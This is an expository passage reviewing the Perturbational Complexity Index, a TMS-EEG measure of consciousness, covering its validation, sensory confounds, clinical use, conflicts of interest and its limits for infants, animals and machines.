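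PCI scores drop when people become drowsy or lightly sedated, and may drop in dementia, but they do not rise when experience becomes more vivid. PCI evidently does not measure how intense or unusual an experience is, so "level of consciousness", the phrase researchers often use for what it measures, is somewhat misleading. This does not count against using PCI in patients, since the clinical question is whether they have any experience at all.

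### Consciousness or cortical performance

These findings strengthen an objection to using PCI as a measure of consciousness. A cortex whose areas exchange signals quickly and selectively can also recognize objects, hold things in memory and make plans. PCI may therefore measure how well the waking cortex performs, which could be different from consciousness. The two would usually occur together, which would explain why the index works. This view would also explain the lower scores in Alzheimer's disease without assuming that the patients are less conscious.

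Massimini's group has a good answer to the objection that PCI only tracks performance, if "performance" means being awake or responding. Patients with unresponsive wakefulness syndrome have their eyes open and usually score low, while people under ketamine do not respond and score high. *Thermodynamics of consciousness* (2026), which Massimini co-wrote, argues that the ketamine result rules out the possibility that PCI simply measures responsiveness or the difference between wakefulness and anesthesia. Psilocybin gives a little further support, because volunteers rated their thinking as significantly more impaired but their PCI did not fall.

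The answer is weaker if "performance" means the cortex's internal processing. A dreaming cortex also recognizes faces, follows a story and produces emotions, so it may work much like a waking one. High scores in REM sleep and under ketamine would then fit both interpretations. To tell them apart, researchers would need a case of complex cortical responses without experience, or the reverse. The first case matters more to doctors, because such a patient would score above the cutoff and the family might wrongly conclude that the patient was conscious.

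### Predicting PCI without a pulse

*Spatiotemporal brain complexity quantifies consciousness outside of perturbation paradigms* presents a model suggesting that the resting brain might already contain the information PCI captures, in which case doctors could do without the coil. The model connects 84 brain regions, and the researchers varied how strongly the regions influence one another. When the connections are weak, the regions act almost independently, and when they are very strong, the whole network settles into a fixed pattern. A simulated pulse increased complexity most at an intermediate strength, the same strength at which the spontaneous patterns of coordination between regions changed most. The researchers call this variation over time "fluidity".

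They then measured fluidity in resting EEG from the 15 volunteers in the anesthesia experiment. It separated wakefulness and ketamine from propofol and xenon perfectly, as PCI had, which suggests that spontaneous activity also contains relevant information. But they tried four resting measures on this small group, and the other three gave different results. One of them, the number of different patterns in which bursts of activity spread across the electrodes, fell under all three drugs, so it was better at detecting anesthesia than experience.

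*Thermodynamics of consciousness* uses a rule from physics that the spontaneous fluctuations of a system at equilibrium are enough to predict how it will respond to a small push. The brain is not at equilibrium, and the researchers estimated how far it departs from this rule by fitting a model to recordings made without a magnetic pulse. They compared this estimate with PCI in three groups.

| Group | Rank correlation with PCI |
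|---|---|
| 8 mice at three depths of anesthesia | 0.68 |
| 15 healthy people, awake and anesthetized | 0.84 |
| 17 patients with disorders of consciousness | 0.60 |

The correlation was weakest in the patients, for whom a substitute would be most useful. The new measure still distinguished unresponsive patients from minimally conscious ones almost as well as PCI did. It also followed their scores on the Coma Recovery Scale more closely, which is not clearly an advantage for a test meant to find consciousness that behavior does not reveal. Among nine other patients with brain damage from lack of oxygen, all the unresponsive ones had the lowest possible PCI. The new measure still varied among these nine but did not reliably separate the diagnoses.

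Direct evidence also shows that spontaneous and evoked complexity can differ. Psilocybin left PCI unchanged but increased the Lempel-Ziv complexity of the volunteers' resting EEG when their eyes were closed. An earlier study of low doses of ketamine had found the same combination. The researchers attribute the increase to more chaotic activity, without any change in the complexity of the causal interactions between regions. In Moscow, two minimally conscious patients had resting EEGs that were judged by eye to be severely abnormal, but their PCI values were 0.53 and 0.61, so a clinic that relied on the visual assessment alone might have underestimated both patients.

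For now, a resting EEG seems best suited to screening. It is quick, most hospitals can record one, and in the Moscow study a mildly abnormal pattern was a good sign of consciousness. The pulse is worth using when the resting EEG looks bad and the patient does not respond.

### Clinical use and commercial interests

PCI remains mainly a research tool. *Clinical utility and prospective of TMS–EEG*, the expert review published in April 2026, considers it an objective way to infer hidden consciousness but says that the complicated equipment and analysis limit its use outside specialist centers. Operators need training and must keep the patient awake, because drowsiness can produce a falsely low score. The review recommends interpreting the result alongside brain scans and other data. Massimini and several of his colleagues co-wrote the review, so it is not an independent assessment of their method.

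Sinitsyn and colleagues report that by 2020, guidelines for diagnosing disorders of consciousness already included PCI as an aid in telling minimally conscious patients from unresponsive ones. According to *A methodological guideline for consciousness assessment via neural electrophysiological activity*, researchers still need to validate TMS-EEG in more varied groups of patients and establish normal ranges for different ages and causes of injury. The low PCI-ST values among healthy people in the Alzheimer's study show why those ranges matter.

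Newer studies are extending the method to other drugs and to treatment. *REcovery from DEXmedetomidine-Induced Unresponsiveness (REDEX)*, the protocol for a small trial in healthy volunteers, includes TMS-EEG measures of complexity during sedation with dexmedetomidine. The trial's main outcome is how long volunteers take to respond again, so it does not test PCI as a diagnostic tool. The 2026 review describes studies in which patients who started with a higher PCI-ST responded better to treatment with repeated magnetic stimulation. None of these studies tests whether patients do better when their doctors know the score.

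Some of the method's developers now have a financial interest in the field. Casali and colleagues declared no competing interests in 2013. The July 2026 paper on thermodynamics lists Massimini as a co-founder and shareholder of Intrinsic Powers, a company spun off from the University of Milan, and Simone Sarasso as an adviser to it. Both men and their colleague Michele Colombo are also named on a patent application related to the assessment of consciousness. According to the paper's declaration, these interests did not affect the article, but they are still a reason to want replications from laboratories with no connection to Milan.

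## Is the index independent of the senses and of behavior?

The title of the 2013 paper describes PCI as "independent of sensory processing and behavior". This assumes that the pulse acts directly on the cortex, without the person having to see, hear or feel anything, and that the person does not have to do anything. Experiments on the role of the senses have given conflicting results. The examination itself requires no behavior, but researchers learned what the scores mean by asking people about their experiences.

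### Hearing and feeling the pulse

When the coil discharges, it makes a loud click that reaches the ear through the air and the skull. The pulse also excites nerves in the scalp and can make nearby muscles twitch, which feels like a tap. The brain responds to both sensations, and the electrodes record this response, called the peripherally evoked potential, together with the response to direct stimulation of the cortex. Gordon, Metsomaa and colleagues (2026) write in *Investigating the effects of TMS-related somatosensory inputs on TMS-evoked potentials* that the peripherally evoked potential usually begins about 70 milliseconds after the pulse, with a negative wave at around 100 milliseconds and a positive one at around 200. Masking noise can cover most of the click, but nobody has found a way to mask the feeling of the tap.

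If much of the recorded response came from these sensations, PCI would partly measure how well a brain processes sound and touch. A conscious patient who was deaf might then score too low, and an unconscious patient whose cortex still reacted to sounds might score too high.

In *The non-transcranial TMS-evoked potential is an inherent source of ambiguity*, Conde, Tomasevic and colleagues (2018) tested how much of the response is sensory. They stimulated 17 healthy young adults at a frontal and a parietal site, both near the midline, because researchers often choose such sites for patients with disorders of consciousness. They put foam under the coil and played masking noise at up to 95 decibels. For the sham stimulation, they gave the scalp a small electric shock and fired the coil on top of a plastic holder 3.6 centimeters high. This reproduced the click and, roughly, the tap, but the electric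 field in the cortex was only about a quarter as strong as with a real pulse.

The real and sham responses looked much alike. At the frontal site, their patterns across the scalp correlated significantly at every moment from 20 to 410 milliseconds after the pulse, and at the parietal site for most of that time. Despite the masking noise, 15 of the 16 people who rated the click's loudness heard it. Correlation compares the shapes of two patterns but not their sizes, so the real pulse may still have added something to the response. But someone who saw only the real recordings could easily have mistaken a sensory response for a direct one.

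Massimini and many other TMS-EEG researchers replied within months in *Reproducibility in TMS-EEG studies* (Belardinelli, Biabani and colleagues, 2019), arguing that Conde's team had barely stimulated the cortex. The team's coil was 45 millimeters across, compared with 70 to 90 in most earlier work, so it activated less tissue at the same peak field. The team had turned up the pulse until the early response reached 6 microvolts, measured against a single electrode on the head. The response was much smaller when measured against the average of all the electrodes, as is usual. With a weak cortical response and an audible click, sensation would dominate the recording wherever the coil was. Other laboratories had recorded sharp early responses that changed with the site and angle of the coil, which a click would not explain.

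This is a plausible account of Conde's data, but Belardinelli and colleagues concede that the same combination may have affected other studies, including some of their own. They compare TMS-EEG to ultrasound, where the operator has to find a clear echo before starting the measurement. If that comparison holds, a PCI value is only as reliable as the operator's evidence that the pulse reached the cortex and that the person did not hear it. They also call realistic sham stimulation "utterly unfeasible" in patients who cannot say how it feels, and the index is intended for these patients.

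Hartwig Siebner, one of the two senior authors on Conde's study, replied with Conde and other colleagues in 2019. *Distilling the essence of TMS-evoked EEG potentials (TEPs)* called for "mechanistic specificity and experimental rigor". Gordon and colleagues cite it for the requirement that a realistic sham closely match everything a person hears and feels during a real pulse. That standard is hard to meet, and Conde's own volunteers felt the sham over a smaller area of scalp than the real pulse. Siebner and Massimini both contributed to the 2026 expert review *Clinical utility and prospective of TMS–EEG*, but Gordon's team still described the debate as substantial that year.

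### Damaged cortex as a control

Brain lesions provide a control without sham stimulation. If the response came mainly from the coil's click and tap, it should appear wherever the operator holds the coil, as long as the patient's nerves, scalp and muscles are intact. In 2015, the Milan and Liège groups published a test of this prediction in three vegetative patients and eight healthy people. The healthy people showed a response at every site, but the patients did not.

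| Damage to the cortex | Where the pulse evoked a response |
|---|---|
| Global, from lack of oxygen | Nowhere |
| One hemisphere, from an injury | Only over the healthy hemisphere |
| One area in each hemisphere, from loss of blood supply | Everywhere except over the two damaged areas |

The patient with global damage adds little evidence, because a cortex in that condition might not respond to sounds either. The other two patients are more informative because they still had working cortex that could have reacted to a click from any direction, yet a pulse over dead tissue produced no measurable response. In these two patients, then, the team had kept sensory responses too small to detect, and the responses over healthy tissue were probably caused directly by the pulse.

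Two patients are a small basis for a general rule, and vegetative patients may react less to sounds and touch than healthy people do. The healthy volunteers' results can't distinguish between the two explanations, because both predict responses at every site. This limits the evidence for PCI in particular, since the cutoff of 0.31 comes largely from people who could hear and feel normally. If sensory responses raised their scores, the cutoff might be wrong for patients who lack those responses.

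### How long the direct response lasts

PCI covers about 300 milliseconds after the pulse, so it matters how much of that period contains direct responses. PCI-ST can cover a longer period. Comolatti, Hassan and colleagues calculated it over 600 milliseconds in *Transcranial magnetic vs intracranial electric stimulation* (2025).

Gordon and colleagues studied whether a sensation changes the direct response to stimulation or merely adds to it. They stimulated the motor cortex and the supplementary motor area, a nearby region close to the midline, in 20 healthy volunteers. If the sensation only adds to the direct response, researchers can isolate that response by subtracting the sham response from the real one.

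The team compared four versions of the sham. In two, it paired both the real and the sham pulse with a shock to the scalp, at three or six times the weakest intensity a person can feel. This was meant to produce the largest possible sensory response, so that the tap of the real pulse could hardly add to it. In the other two, it gave the shock only with the sham pulse, on the scalp or the shoulder, and adjusted it until the sham evoked late waves as large as those from the real pulse.

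After subtraction, the direct responses did not differ significantly between the four versions in the first 110 milliseconds. In a further test, they were statistically equivalent at around 30, 50 and 110 milliseconds for the motor cortex, and at around 30 and 55 milliseconds for the supplementary motor area. So even strong sensations seem to leave the early cortical response unchanged, which supports PCI. At around 250 milliseconds, however, pulses to the supplementary motor area appeared to alter the sensory response, in which case simple subtraction would not cleanly isolate the direct response.

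Gordon's team also sees little evidence that scalp waves later than 150 milliseconds come from direct stimulation, although it notes preliminary recordings from inside the skull that show responses up to 400 milliseconds. If the team is right, the second half of the PCI window contains mostly sensory responses and noise. But the team adjusted its shams to match the waves at one electrode between 170 and 350 milliseconds, assuming those waves were sensory. Subtraction would have removed any direct response mixed in with them, so the experiment could hardly have found a late direct response at that electrode. The team also used weak pulses on the motor cortex, 10% below the threshold for a muscle twitch, because a twitch sends its own signals back to the brain.

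Stopping the calculation at 150 milliseconds would preserve the main difference between conscious and unconscious people, whose responses diverged most between 50 and 150 milliseconds in the 2013 data. But the large negative sensory wave falls in the same period. In wakefulness, the index also kept growing after 150 milliseconds, so stopping there could lower waking scores, and researchers would have to derive a new cutoff score.

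Another way to identify late direct responses is to move the coil. A click sounds much the same wherever the coil is, so a response that depends on the stimulated area is more likely to be direct. *Investigating the origin of TMS-evoked brain potentials* compared the motor cortex with the angular gyrus, farther back, in 20 people. The response patterns differed for only about 80 milliseconds, and the later peaks, at 100 and 180 milliseconds, were similar and apparently sensory. By contrast, *The specific spatiotemporal evolution of TMS-evoked potentials* used pulses optimized for their effect on the cortex, kept sensations to a minimum, and found that responses to motor and premotor stimulation differed for up to 300 milliseconds, even in individual people. With realistic sham stimulation and strong shocks to the scalp, the differences were marginal or absent.

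The longer-lasting result is impressive because the motor and premotor cortex are next to each other. It suggests that direct responses can fill most of the PCI window when the operator finds an effective position and intensity, but it does not show that they did so in every earlier PCI session.

In *Recognizing EEG responses to active TMS vs. sham stimulations* (2026), Keihani, Donati, Massimini and colleagues trained a neural network on 27,590 recordings from 33 healthy people to label each moment from 20 to 320 milliseconds after the pulse as real or sham. The network was moderately accurate on single pulses and more than 75% accurate on averages of 20, but did no better than chance on recordings made before the pulse. Real and sham responses therefore differ. But the network processes each recording forward and backward, so it can use an obvious early difference to label a later moment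 correctly. Its accuracy does not prove that the late responses differ too.

Stimulation from inside the skull avoids the click and tap of the magnetic coil, and PCI-ST still falls in deep sleep. Comolatti and colleagues confirmed the drop in 2025 with scalp recordings of responses to both intracranial and magnetic pulses. In people who were awake, intracranial pulses evoked much larger, slower responses and then suppressed cortical activity, while magnetic pulses set off repeated waves. The intracranial recordings therefore can't show how much of a waking TMS-EEG response is sensory.

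The most direct test would be to calculate PCI for sham responses, and for real responses after subtracting the sham responses. No published study appears to have done this. If awake people scored far below 0.31 on the sham responses, and the subtraction hardly changed their real scores, the sensory objection would be much weaker. Both datasets that Keihani and colleagues used contain real and sham recordings, so a first test would need no new volunteers.

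Gordon and colleagues adjusted two of their shams by watching the EEG instead of asking people what they felt, so the method might in principle also work with patients who cannot answer. The procedure needs improvement first, because it took 10 to 15 minutes, and the late sensory responses did not match for one combination of site and shock.

### How behavior enters the calibration

Researchers can measure PCI without the patient following an instruction or answering a question. Staying awake and reasonably still is enough. Interpreting the result does depend on behavior, however, because the cutoff is based on what 150 people reported about their own experience.

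Critics can object that the validation of PCI is circular. Researchers introduced PCI because behavior is an unreliable guide to consciousness, and then used a form of behavior, verbal report, to decide which scores indicate consciousness. When PCI and the bedside examination give different results for a patient, it is not obvious why clinicians should trust the index over the examination.

The usual defense is that a measure can be trusted beyond the evidence that first supported it. People once judged temperature by touch, and they came to trust early thermometers partly because the readings agreed with touch in clear cases. Later, they trusted thermometers over touch. In the same way, researchers can validate PCI on people whose reports nobody has reason to doubt, and then apply it to people with similar brains who cannot report. Unresponsive patients may lack only the ability to speak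 or move, and losing that ability should not change what a complex cortical response means.

Even in clear cases, a report of no experience is weaker evidence than a report of experience. Someone who describes a dream almost certainly had one, but people can also have an experience and forget it. This is a particular concern with midazolam, which impairs memory. If some volunteers with low scores were conscious but formed no memories, a low PCI would be weaker evidence of unconsciousness than the calibration suggests.

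Physicists could also compare different kinds of thermometer and explain why they agreed, whereas neuroscientists still disagree about what consciousness is. The defense of PCI therefore depends heavily on how similar a patient's brain is to those of the 150 people. The case is good for many injured adults, since the 150 included brain-injured patients who could communicate. It is weaker for someone whose injury has changed the cortex in ways that no communicating patient shares.

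### Infants, animals and machines

In *Tests for consciousness in humans and beyond* (2024), Tim Bayne, Anil Seth, Massimini and colleagues argue that most proposed tests for consciousness are of limited use, and that many of the populations that most need a test have none. They discuss early human development, brain injury, other species, artificial intelligence and neural organoids (small pieces of brain-like tissue grown in a laboratory).

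Infants have human brains, but they cannot confirm a score by reporting what they experience. Their cortical connections are immature and carry signals more slowly, so a complex response might take longer than 300 milliseconds to develop. A low score could therefore reflect immaturity rather than a lack of experience. A high score would be more informative, because immaturity would not easily explain it, but applying the adult cutoff to infants would still be a guess.

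Researchers have also had to change the measurement for other animals, and scores based on the firing of neurons are not interchangeable with scores from human scalp recordings. Researchers can compare the same animal awake and anesthetized, and a drop in complexity shows that its brain changes in a way that accompanies loss of consciousness in people. But to interpret this drop as a loss of consciousness, they have to assume that the awake animal is conscious. That assumption is reasonable for a mouse, whose cortex resembles ours in many ways. An octopus has no cortex, so similarity to humans gives little guidance about what its score would mean.

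A machine's similarity to a brain can be superficial. *COALIA*, a computer model of the human brain, produces a response to a simulated pulse that looks much like a real one. After a pulse to the right motor cortex, activity reaches the right precuneus, toward the back of the brain, within 40 milliseconds and the left precuneus at about 60, as it did in a human recording. The response lasts 250 milliseconds in the model and 350 in the person. Few people would conclude that the model is nearly as conscious as the person. According to IIT, whether the computer is conscious depends on its circuits, not on the brain they simulate.

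Encryption software is much simpler, but it could score even higher on PCI. If the perturbation is a change to one digit of the input, about half of the output changes, in a pattern that compression can hardly shrink. Repeating the change gives the same result each time, so averaging would not remove the pattern. Yet nobody has reason to think that the software is conscious. A high score is evidence of consciousness in an adult human because other adults with high scores have reported experiences, but no comparable group exists for any machine.
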